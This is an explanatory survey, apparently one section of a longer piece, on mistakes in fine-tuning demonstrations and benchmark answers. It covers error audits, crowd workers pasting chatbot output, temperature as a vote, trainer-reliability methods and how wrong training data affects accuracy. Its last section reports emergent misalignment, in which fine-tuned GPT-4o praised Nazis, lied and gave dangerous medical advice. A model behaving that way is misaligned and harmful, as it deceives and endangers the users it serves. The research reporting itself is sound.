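AI companies mostly keep their demonstrations private, so much of the public evidence about mistakes in written answers comes from benchmarks, sets of questions with reference answers that researchers use to test models. Writing a reference answer is similar to writing a demonstration, and specialists wrote many of the recent benchmarks.

The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts checked all of them with the help of language models. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

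Many repairs dealt with unclear wording, broken notation or a faulty explanation of a correct answer, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong. But when the final answer itself was defective, it was usually incorrect rather than incomplete or ambiguous. In one case, the question was how often a language model should accept tokens proposed by an identical copy of itself. The person who wrote the answer said the rate would be below 100% because of small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations, but in theory it is exactly 100%. Zhai and colleagues also found that the kinds of defect varied systematically by subject, which purely random slips would not produce.

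How many errors an audit finds depends heavily on what it counts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Ansari and colleagues found defects in at least 86 of 202 physics questions from the same exam, but they included questions that were ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption. They checked five other physics sets as well:

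| Question set | Main source of questions | Questions reviewed | Defective questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | Specialists | 98 of 202 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | Specialists | 50 of 50 | 30 |
| CritPt | Specialists | 56 of 70 | 21 |
| PHYBench | Physics students | 56 of 100 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | Existing exercises and exams | 74 of 100 | 26 |
| UGPhysics | Existing exercises and exams | 22 of 100 | 18 |

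Physicists examined questions from CMT-Benchmark and CritPt regardless of how any model had done on them. For the other four sets, they examined only the questions on which the original grading had marked the model GPT-5.6-Sol wrong, so the unexamined questions may also contain defects. The reviewers could also be wrong. When two of them checked the same question in these four sets, they gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and a third reviewer settled the other cases.

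The specialists' sets had the highest rates, but their questions were new and very difficult, whereas teachers and students have probably already corrected many mistakes in old exercises. The way people build hard benchmarks also raises the rate of mistakes. At a workshop described in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a question qualified only if at most three of five models answered it correctly. A wrong reference answer helps a question pass this kind of filter, because a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. The rates in the table are therefore probably higher than specialists' error rates on ordinary prompts.

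Audits of broader sets have found fewer errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contain errors. Its own audit removed 5.3% of 69,168 test items, about half of them because the reference answer was wrong. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in a set about culture to 18.2% in a medical one. Besides advanced subject knowledge, a task can also be difficult because it requires precision about every word, as translating English sentences into formal logic does. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the items it checked from two sets that involve such translation.

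Direct measurements of fine-tuning data are rarer. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) examined 40 answers from a dataset that a chatbot had written to train a smaller model to give advice. Eleven contained a clearly false claim, or sixteen by a broader count. A language model judged the answers, and the sample was so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 55%.

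### Trainers who use chatbots

Demonstrations that people are supposed to write may also come from a chatbot. In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's launch, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed, then applied it to 46 new summaries. It classified 15 (33%) or 21 (46%) of them as a chatbot's work, depending on how strict the cutoff was.

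The sample was small, but records of the workers' keystrokes supported the result. The program didn't classify any of the five summaries that workers had typed entirely by hand as a chatbot's. A larger follow-up by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, estimated that about a third of workers on another platform, Prolific, used chatbots for the same task. Asking workers directly not to use one, and showing them the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it, reduced the estimate from 28% to 16%.

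Later measurements vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in summer 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use, such as pasted text. They suspected fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They couldn't confirm individual cases, and a short opinion survey is less work than summarising a medical abstract, so the lower figure for Prolific isn't evidence of a decline since 2023. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who had paid crowd workers to write text, and 44 out of 100 had noticed answers from chatbots. Six of those 44 said they had kept such answers in their data without special treatment.

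A pasted answer may well be better than what the worker would have written. As early as 2023, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at labelling tweets and news articles. In the follow-up study on Prolific, summaries that the program attributed to a chatbot kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others. They were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27%. Pasting could therefore reduce the number of mistakes in a set of demonstrations, but more of the remaining mistakes would be shared. If trainers mostly paste, the limit on what fine-tuning can teach depends on what the chatbot they paste from knows.

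These studies cover crowd workers on open platforms. AI companies can avoid such workers by selecting and monitoring their own trainers, but the companies that now supply specialists have found that the problem persists even then.

### Does hiring specialists help?

As chatbots improved, AI companies needed trainers who knew more. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, explains that judging medical advice takes medical training. Mercor is a large supplier of such experts, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Moneywise's *Workers are treated like cattle*, citing Bloomberg, says that Mercor has tens of thousands of experts, including doctors, lawyers and investment bankers, and pays its contractors more than $2 million a day in total. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that contractors must install time-tracking software and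 that the company had caught some of them using AI to rate the output of AI models.

None of the audits described here directly tested whether specialists make fewer mistakes than generalists. A direct test would give both groups the same prompts, then have other experts count the errors without knowing who wrote each response. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Specialists should make fewer mistakes out of ignorance, like those of the contractors who missed bugs because they didn't know a Python library. It is less clear that expertise prevents slips. Ansari and colleagues describe a question about the apparent angles between stars whose author derived the correct algebraic expression but got the final arithmetic wrong. A specialist can also follow a faulty instruction or paste in a chatbot's answer as easily as anyone else. Expertise also isn't always the only way to get good data. Velutharambath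 and colleagues cite research from 2008 in which the combined judgements of several non-experts matched the quality of an expert's on language tasks.

Checking seems to help even experts. At the Leipzig workshop, contributors had to write out a full solution to each question, and in several cases doing so revealed a mistake. Many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing how the models replied. When they could see one another's questions, the discussions led to further corrections, including some major ones.

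## Which mistakes cancel out and which survive

Careful checking removes mistakes before training. Some of the mistakes it misses can cancel out later if developers lower the model's temperature, which makes it more likely to give the most common answer among its trainers. This works well for mistakes that trainers make independently, but it makes shared mistakes worse.

### How low temperature works like a vote

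The temperature $\tau$ adjusts a model's learned probabilities before it picks its words. If the model has learned to give answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$, then at temperature $\tau$ it gives that answer with probability

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which widens the gap between common and rare answers. Near zero, the most probable answer gets almost all the probability.

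Suppose 50% of trainers answer a question correctly, 30% give one wrong answer and 20% give another. With ordinary sampling, a perfect copy is right 50% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the copy is right 0.25 / 0.38 = 66% of the time. Now suppose instead that 60% of trainers share a misconception and the other 40% are right. The same procedure then works against the right answer:

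| Temperature | Copy is right when trainers split 50/30/20 | Copy is right when 60% share a misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 2% |
| Near zero | 100% | 0% |

Low-temperature sampling favors the most common answer among the trainers, even if most of them didn't give it, though Zhang and colleagues describe the process as a majority vote. If 20% of trainers know the answer and the other 80% all make different mistakes, the right answer is by far the most common. But a misconception held by only 30% of trainers can win if 25% know the answer and the rest make varied guesses.

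Chatbots apply the temperature to each token and not to whole answers, so a low temperature can produce a wrong answer even when most trainers know the right one. Suppose 60% of trainers know that California's capital is Sacramento, but 20% begin their answer with "Sacramento", 20% with "The capital" and 20% with "It's". The other 40% all begin with "Los Angeles". At a temperature near zero the model writes "Los", because that is the most common first token. A style guide that makes trainers phrase their answers the same way would prevent this.

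### The same 200 mistakes, spread out or concentrated

Take a set of 10,000 demonstrations divided equally among 50 topics, so that each topic has 200. To keep things simple, let each topic be a single question that trainers answer 200 times. Altogether, 200 of the answers are wrong. If trainers make these mistakes evenly across topics, each topic has four wrong answers and 196 right ones. At the other extreme, all 200 wrong answers are in one topic and agree with each other. This is how a perfect copy does on a test that covers the topics equally:

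| | Four mistakes in every topic | All 200 mistakes in one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, all topics | 98% | 98% |
| Temperature near zero, all topics | 100% | 98% |
| Temperature near zero, worst topic | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature removes every mistake in the first case and none in the second. Even if only 101 of the 200 answers on a topic were wrong in the same way, they would outnumber the other 99, and the model would still get the topic wrong.

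These two datasets have the same overall error rate, so a random check of 100 demonstrations would find about two mistakes in either, on average. To tell the datasets apart, a developer has to look at where the mistakes are and whether they are consistent with each other. Real flaws do cluster by subject, as they did in the *Jais 3* audit.

### When the vote beats every trainer

If all trainers answer the same kinds of questions, a model that samples from its learned probabilities without changing them can't outscore its best trainer. Zhang and colleagues prove three further results about lowering the temperature.

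By their Proposition 2, if a model would outscore the best trainer by always giving its most probable answer, then it also does so at every temperature below some threshold. Otherwise, no such threshold exists. This is because as the temperature approaches zero, the model comes closer to always giving its most probable answer, and its expected score approaches the score it would get by doing so. Whether low temperature helps therefore depends entirely on how often the most common answer is right.

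Proposition 3 considers a single trainer who gives the best answer some of the time and otherwise picks at random from all the possible answers. Suppose there are four options and the trainer picks at random 80% of the time. The trainer is then right 20% + 80%/4 = 40% of the time and gives each wrong answer 20% of the time. At low temperature, a model trained to copy this person picks their most common answer, so it is always right even though the trainer is usually wrong. This works only if the trainer's errors are random each time. Somebody who believes that the capital is Los Angeles will write it every time, and a model trained to copy that person will repeat the mistake.

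In Proposition 4, each trainer is perfect in one field and guesses at random in all the others. With ten trainers, ten equally common fields and four options per question, each trainer scores 10% + 90%/4 = 32.5%. On any question, the right answer gets the specialist's vote plus, on average, a quarter of the other nine votes, or 32.5%, while each wrong answer gets 22.5%. A low-temperature copy picks the most common answer, so it is right in every field. It therefore outscores every trainer on a test that covers more than one field, but only ties with the specialist on a test that covers one.

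The result is fragile because it assumes that people outside their field guess evenly. Suppose one wrong option is tempting, so that non-specialists choose it 40% of the time and each of the other three options 20% of the time. The tempting option then gets 36% of the vote and the right answer 28%, so a modest shared preference is enough to outvote the one person who knows the answer.

### Chess players who make different blunders

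Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where it is easy to measure how well a model and its trainers perform. They trained three language models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the chess website Lichess. The first model's training data included only players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. Each game was a line of text listing the moves and the result, without the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

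At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. The third model did not outperform the players whose games it was trained on.

The gains came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased how often it chose Stockfish's preferred move from 23% to 30%. Stockfish's estimate of its chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This unevenness fits how amateurs usually play, making reasonable moves until one bad blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one.

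Few chess positions occur often enough for a literal vote among the players who reached them. After about fifteen moves, most positions in the dataset are unique, so the model has to combine what players did in similar positions, much as a chatbot generalises from similar prompts.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because its training games were not varied enough. They measured how widely players' choices differed in common positions and found the most variety among players rated up to 1000 and the least among those rated up to 1500. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Stronger players would then have fewer independent mistakes to cancel out, and more of their weaknesses would come from things that none of them understand.

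This is plausible, but three datasets are not many, and the measurement mainly covers openings and endgames. All three models were the same size and had to follow the game without seeing a board, so perhaps a model like this has difficulty getting much beyond 1500. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but this doesn't show that the models surpassed the people they learned from. They stress that their method removes errors and isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could.

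### Specialists and combined knowledge

Abreu and colleagues think a model that copies its trainers can surpass them in three ways. In "skill denoising", the trainers' independent mistakes cancel out. In "skill selection", the model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it. In skill generalization, it combines facts from different trainers.

They tested all three with their network of about 54,500 fictional facts. To test denoising, the program chose each simulated trainer's errors separately. When 100 trainers each had only 20% of the facts right, the model was over 80% accurate at temperature zero. The wrong answers were so scattered that the correct answer, given by about a fifth of the trainers, was usually more common than any single wrong one.

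To study selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subjects and gave each trainer different strengths. They also varied how strictly trainers kept to subjects they knew. At the strictest setting, the probability that a trainer wrote down a fact equaled their accuracy in its subject. At looser settings, trainers wrote more about subjects they didn't know. The model was more accurate at stricter settings. With enough trainers, it was nearly perfect, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

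Abreu and colleagues present selection as a way around shared misconceptions, and in principle it is. But the simulation again seems to have generated errors separately for each trainer, so it doesn't show how much specialisation would be needed to overcome a shared misconception. The amount is probably large, because a specialist competing with nine people who share a misconception has to write more than nine times as many answers on the subject as each of them. Developers can arrange this by sending medical questions only to doctors, but it won't happen if trainers pick up whichever task comes next.

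The generalization experiment used a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, and trainers who made no mistakes. Each test question, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film had received, joined two facts, and no trainer knew both. To show the model what such questions look like, the researchers included up to 80,000 examples in which one trainer did know both facts. With all 80,000, the model answered 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with 20% for simply naming the most common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37%.

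When the model was allowed to name the screenwriter before the award, its accuracy rose above 60%. Answering in steps turns the problem back into selection, because some trainer knows the answer to each step. The model had learned the separate facts almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in combining them.

### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a well-known early test of shared mistakes, contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, including the one about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers tested GPT-3 and other models of the time on these questions. Most were base models, so the "trainers" here are the people who wrote the web, but the training objective is the same as in SFT. Lin and colleagues call an answer an *imitative falsehood* if it is false and has a high probability in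 the model's training text.

The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Lin and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of zero, so each was already giving its most probable answer, which can be the false one when a misconception is popular.

Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model wrote that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest wrote that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models imitate web text more closely, including its superstitions. They did better on questions that had the same wording but didn't involve misconceptions, which counts against another explanation Lin and colleagues considered, that the odd wording of their questions confused large models in particular.

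The researchers produced 437 of the questions by trying candidates on GPT-3 and throwing out those it consistently got right, so the 58% isn't a typical error rate. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which favours models that say little.

The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update, reports that the most capable models now often score highest. It says Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level on a new version with two options per question. Even base models seem to improve with size, though chatbots do substantially better than base models of similar general ability. The update attributes part of this to training that targets truthfulness after pretraining, and notes that developers may use TruthfulQA itself, or questions like it, while designing that training.

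Scores on the two-option version should be treated with some caution, because a model could pick out true answers by their style. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple program that did this with 69% accuracy without seeing the questions. It used only six features of style, such as an answer's length and whether it opened with a negation. However, the ranking of models stayed largely the same when the researchers removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem. The 2021 results aren't affected, because the models had to write their own answers.

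Modern models still share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. So if trainers paste answers from different chatbots, their mistakes may agree almost as much as if they had all used the same one.

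### Inferring who is reliable

A simple vote gives every trainer the same weight. Suppose three trainers answer yes-no questions, one with 90% accuracy and the others with 60%, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, so it would be better to use only the best trainer's answers. If yes and no are equally likely, the ideal weight for a trainer with accuracy $a$ is $\log \frac{a}{1-a}$. That is about 2.2 for the best trainer and 0.4 for each of the others, so the other two together can't outvote the best one.

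Developers usually don't know how accurate each trainer is. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed estimating this from the agreement between trainers' answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Dawid-Skene model gives each trainer a table of how often they give each possible answer when a particular answer is true. A program estimates the true answers, uses them to estimate the tables, uses the tables to improve the estimated answers, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle. The key assumption is that trainers' mistakes are independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one trainer's response gives no information about another's.

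With three trainers and yes-no questions, it is possible to do a simplified version by hand. Let $b_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for a trainer who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. If mistakes are independent, trainers $i$ and $j$ agree with probability

$$\frac{1 + b_i b_j}{2}$$

In the example, the best trainer agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. These rates give products of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $b^2 = 0.64$ for the best trainer, so $b = 0.8$ and the accuracy is 90%. This calculation doesn't require looking up any answers, but it assumes that trainers do better than chance, because the same rates would also fit three people who are usually wrong.

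Now suppose that the two weaker trainers learned from the same unreliable textbook and always give the same answer, still with 60% accuracy. The best trainer agrees with each of them 58% of the time, as before, but they always agree with each other. The same calculation now puts their accuracy at 100% and the best trainer's at 58%, because their shared errors count as agreement. Weighting the trainers by these estimates is worse than simply choosing the wrong expert, because the result appears to be supported by evidence.

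Real annotators do share mistakes. Chu, Ma and Wang (2020), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, examined a set of music clips in which 63.6% of annotators had mislabelled metal as rock and 38.6% had mislabelled disco as pop. Their method uses one table for the confusions common to all annotators and a separate table for each annotator's own. This improved results on the datasets they tried, but the method still has to infer from the labels and the clips which confusions are common.

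Dawid-Skene can also go wrong when workers specialise. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example where a simple majority vote does better. It has two types of question and two groups of workers, each expert in one type and ignorant of the other. Dawid-Skene gives each worker the same weight on both types, so a worker who gets a high weight because of their answers on one type keeps that weight on the other.

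### Learning reliability during fine-tuning

Dawid-Skene needs several answers to each question, but developers often pay for only one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, present a method that works with one answer per question, provided the developer records who gave it. They treat each answer as a mixture of the right answer, for which the model's own prediction stands in, and a random guess. If there are $K$ options, the probability that trainer $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ is

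$$\beta_i\, p(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - \beta_i}{K}$$

Here $p$ is the model's prediction and $\beta_i$, between 0 and 1, is the trainer's reliability. Training adjusts the model and all the reliabilities together to make the observed answers as probable as possible. If every $\beta_i$ is 1, this is ordinary SFT.

The effect is to weaken the influence of answers that look like guesses. Compared with ordinary SFT, each answer's pull on the model shrinks to the fraction

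$$\frac{\beta_i\, p(y \mid x)}{\beta_i\, p(y \mid x) + (1-\beta_i)/K}$$

Suppose a trainer chooses among four options and picks one to which the model gives a probability of only 10%. If the trainer's reliability is 0.9, the answer keeps 78% of its effect on the model, so the model still learns from the unlikely answer. If the trainer's reliability is 0.1, the answer keeps just 4% of its effect.

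Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets that identify each annotator, using Flan-T5 models with up to 780 million parameters. From each dataset they kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference answers. These are the accuracies for the 250-million-parameter model when it could use every annotator's answers:

| Task | REALM | Ordinary SFT | Majority vote, then SFT | Dawid-Skene, then SFT |
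|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 93.5% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 73.1% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 89.3% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 61.5% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% |

REALM performed best on the top three tasks, and also did so with the larger model and with one answer per question. It made no real difference on the fourth task, where trained raters of similar quality had labelled the comments. Keeping only the best and worst annotators exaggerates the differences between annotators, so the gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary team.

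In simulations with known reliabilities, REALM beat ordinary SFT in 152 of 162 configurations, by five percentage points on average. It ranked the trainers correctly, although it tended to underestimate the worst ones. Dawid-Skene did badly when one good trainer worked with two bad ones. On a set of four-option science questions, the two bad trainers pulled its estimates towards a false consensus, so accuracy was 19.4%, worse than guessing, compared with 56.6% for REALM.

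In one simulation, REALM seems to have overcome a shared mistake. The trainers answered questions about everyday physics, and one was right 90% of the time while the other two were right 10% of the time. Each question had only two options, so all wrong answers to it were the same, and about 63% of the training answers were wrong. Ordinary SFT brought the largest model down to 26% accuracy, but REALM reached 76%, probably because the pretrained model already favoured the good trainer's answers enough for REALM to identify the other two trainers as unreliable.

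Giving unreliable trainers less influence corrects a mistake only if the trainers who make it are unreliable in general. REALM assigns each trainer one reliability score for all questions in a task, so a doctor who is right about nearly everything keeps almost full influence when repeating a common medical myth. If every trainer believes that coughing stops a heart attack, and the base model has learned the same claim from the web, their answers match the model's prediction and REALM has no basis for treating any of them as wrong. Dawid-Skene can't detect the mistake either, because the trainers all agree. REALM also needs a fixed list of options, so it can't yet be applied to the free-text answers that chatbots mostly learn from.

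## What wrong answers in the training data do to a model

How often trainers make mistakes doesn't reliably predict how often the model will. Supervised fine-tuning is short and the base model already knows a great deal, so wrong answers may hardly affect accuracy until there are many of them. But in some experiments, training on bad advice about one subject has made models give harmful answers about others.

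### How accuracy falls as wrong answers increase

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Jian Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers about coding, finance, health or law, varying the share of wrong answers from 10% to 90%. For every subject except coding, they used obvious errors in some runs and subtle ones in others. A model trained mostly on obviously wrong legal answers produced the claim that home insurance never covers fire damage. One trained mostly on subtly wrong legal answers produced the claim that US patents go to whoever invents something first, which used to be true.

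The researchers asked each model about 100 new questions on its subject and had another language model grade the answers. These are the percentages that the grader called poor or dangerous:

| Wrong answers in training | Coding | Finance | Health | Law | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 84% | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| 75% | 29% | 57% | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 0% |
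| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By this measure, the models did about as well as the original GPT-4o when up to a quarter of the training answers were wrong. Performance fell steeply when most of the answers were wrong. In their results section, Ouyang, T and Jin call the effect of 10–25% wrong data insignificant, but their abstract and conclusion say that even this much causes a dramatic loss of performance, which their figures don't support.

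Fine-tuning reduced the share of answers that the grader called excellent. In law, the share fell from 78% for the original GPT-4o to 9% for the model whose training data was 10% wrong. Errors probably weren't the main reason, because the share was only slightly lower, at 6%, when half of the data was wrong. The models may have learned to write plainer answers, like those in the training data. A model fine-tuned on entirely correct answers would have settled this, but the researchers didn't train one.

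The sharp drop beyond 50% looks much like the result of a vote. The models answered at a temperature of zero, so the wrong demonstrations changed an answer only if they outweighed both the right ones and what GPT-4o had learned in pretraining.

A smaller model showed no such threshold. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma-2-2B (about two billion parameters) on worked solutions to competition maths problems, then tested it on 500 other problems. A larger model wrote the solutions, and for some sets the researchers told it to make them completely flawed, with invented formulas and false lemmas.

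| Solutions used for training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Written by people, correct | 17% |
| Written by a model, right final answer | 23% |
| Same, but 25% completely flawed | 18% |
| Same, but 50% completely flawed | 14% |
| Same, but 75% completely flawed | 12% |
| All completely flawed | 8% |

Chandra and colleagues report a maximum drop of nine percentage points compared with training on solutions written by people. Compared with training on model-written solutions that reached the right answer, the drop is 15 points, or about two thirds of the score, and the score already falls five points when 25% of the solutions are flawed. The researchers say the model tolerated this amount, meaning it still did about as well as it did with human solutions. The model trained only on flawed solutions did worse than the base model, which solved 12% of the problems without any examples in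 its prompt.

### Why some models and tasks tolerate more errors

The two experiments differ in almost every respect, so neither gives a general limit. GPT-4o, a large chatbot, could already answer nearly all of the test questions and only had to keep doing so, while Gemma, a small base model, failed most of them and had to learn a skill from the demonstrations.

The number of ways to be wrong also matters. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three older models on three tasks. In one task, the models learned to label reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers reversed 40% of the labels, accuracy fell from 94% to 58% for Qwen2, from 91% to 76% for GPT-2, and from 94% to 85% for Llama-2. In another, the models learned to translate English into French. When the researchers replaced 40% of the French sentences with unrelated ones, Llama-2's score on BLEU,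 a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 52.0 to 50.4.

This is what one would expect if scattered errors cancel out, because a review has only one possible wrong label, while unrelated French sentences don't consistently teach any one wrong translation. But GPT-2, which could barely translate even after training on clean data, lost almost two thirds of its score, from 5.1 to 1.8. The individual figures deserve little weight, because some of the study's results are erratic. Llama-2, for example, did much better on a question-answering task with 40% wrong answers than with 30%.

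The same researchers found that spelling and grammar errors made almost no difference, but they put these errors in the models' input texts, not in the answers that the models learned to give.

A wrong answer can also contain a lot that is right. Chandra and colleagues collected solutions in which the larger model reached the wrong final answer. Developers normally throw these away. After training on them, Gemma-2-2B solved 19% of the competition problems, slightly more than after training on correct human solutions. On easier school maths it solved 40%, compared with 29% after training on the human solutions and 38% after training on model-written solutions with the right final answer.

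The researchers read ten of the failed solutions and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten with the right final answer, and four were fundamentally flawed. One of these four counted the same course programmes more than once and reached the right total by luck. Checking only the final answer is therefore a poor way to tell good demonstrations from bad ones. It works better on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach an exact target and a nearly correct sequence is of little use. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% on Countdown after training on successful solutions and 16% after training on failed ones.

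Chandra and colleagues also cite work by Havrilla and Iyer, who distinguish a single miscalculation from an error in logic that corrupts every later step. Models tolerated many miscalculations in their training data but were sensitive to even a few errors in logic. If this holds for trainers' answers, an arithmetic mistake does less harm than a misunderstood method.

Partly wrong solutions written by a model can be better for training than correct ones written by people. Chandra and colleagues think this is partly because models learn more easily from text that resembles what they would write. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's average loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.57 on the model-written ones. To test this idea, the researchers had the larger model reword the human solutions without changing their content. After training on the reworded solutions, Gemma-2-2B solved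 20% of the problems instead of 17%, and a larger version, Gemma-2-9B, solved 37% instead of 30%. The rewording may also have made some solutions clearer, but it should have added little knowledge. So a model can learn less from a trainer's correct answer because of how the trainer writes.

### When the model resists a correct answer

In the cases so far, the base model was right and some of the demonstrations were wrong. Sometimes the trainer gives the correct answer, but the base model is confident in a wrong one and fine-tuning doesn't correct it.

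In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models on the examples used to train them. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the trainer's answer as the correct option, and asked it several times. They counted an example as unlearned if the model picked the trainer's answer less than 20% of the time. Across ten datasets, about 15% of examples were unlearned even after the training loss had stopped falling.

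The researchers attribute these failures to several causes, including contradictory demonstrations, too little training and facts that the base model lacks. They attribute about 13% of the unlearned examples to conflicts with the base model's beliefs. To find these conflicts, they asked the base model the questions and looked for wrong answers to which it gave a high probability. These confident errors made up between 9% and 15% of the examples in four question sets about science, common sense, social situations and medicine.

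A simplified calculation shows why confidence makes a difference. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the base model gives the right one a probability $p$. Let $s = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which is negative when the model favours the wrong answer and zero when it considers both equally likely. If training adjusts $s$ directly, each small step on the right answer raises $s$ by an amount proportional to $1-p$. The number of steps needed to reach zero is then proportional to

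$$1 - s - e^{s}$$

This is about 0.7 when the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 60%, 5.6 when it gives 99%, and 7.9 when it gives 99.9%. Although the loss pushes hardest against confident mistakes, the 99% mistake takes between seven and eight times as many steps to correct as the 60% one. An SFT dataset may contain only one demonstration on the subject, and developers often train on the whole dataset only a few times.

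The same calculation helps the model when the trainer is wrong. A base model that assigns 99% probability to Sacramento needs many demonstrations of "Los Angeles" before it switches. This may partly explain why GPT-4o withstood training data with 25% wrong answers so well.

Xue and colleagues tried to correct confident errors by pretraining the base model further before SFT, on a mixture of general text and reliable documents about the disputed facts. This raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. For one model, Qwen-7B, the share of confident errors on medical questions fell from 14.5% to 10.7%, so about three quarters remained. The documents helped, but confidence may not have been the obstacle, since extra training on a subject can help in other ways. The multiple-choice format may also have exaggerated the problem. The models trained on written answers, and a model that could reproduce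 a trainer's answer might still fail to pick it from a list.

### From bad advice to bad behaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of coding answers with security flaws that the answers didn't mention. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

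Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that ordinary bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o invent 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtle ones contained more technical detail and were harder to notice.

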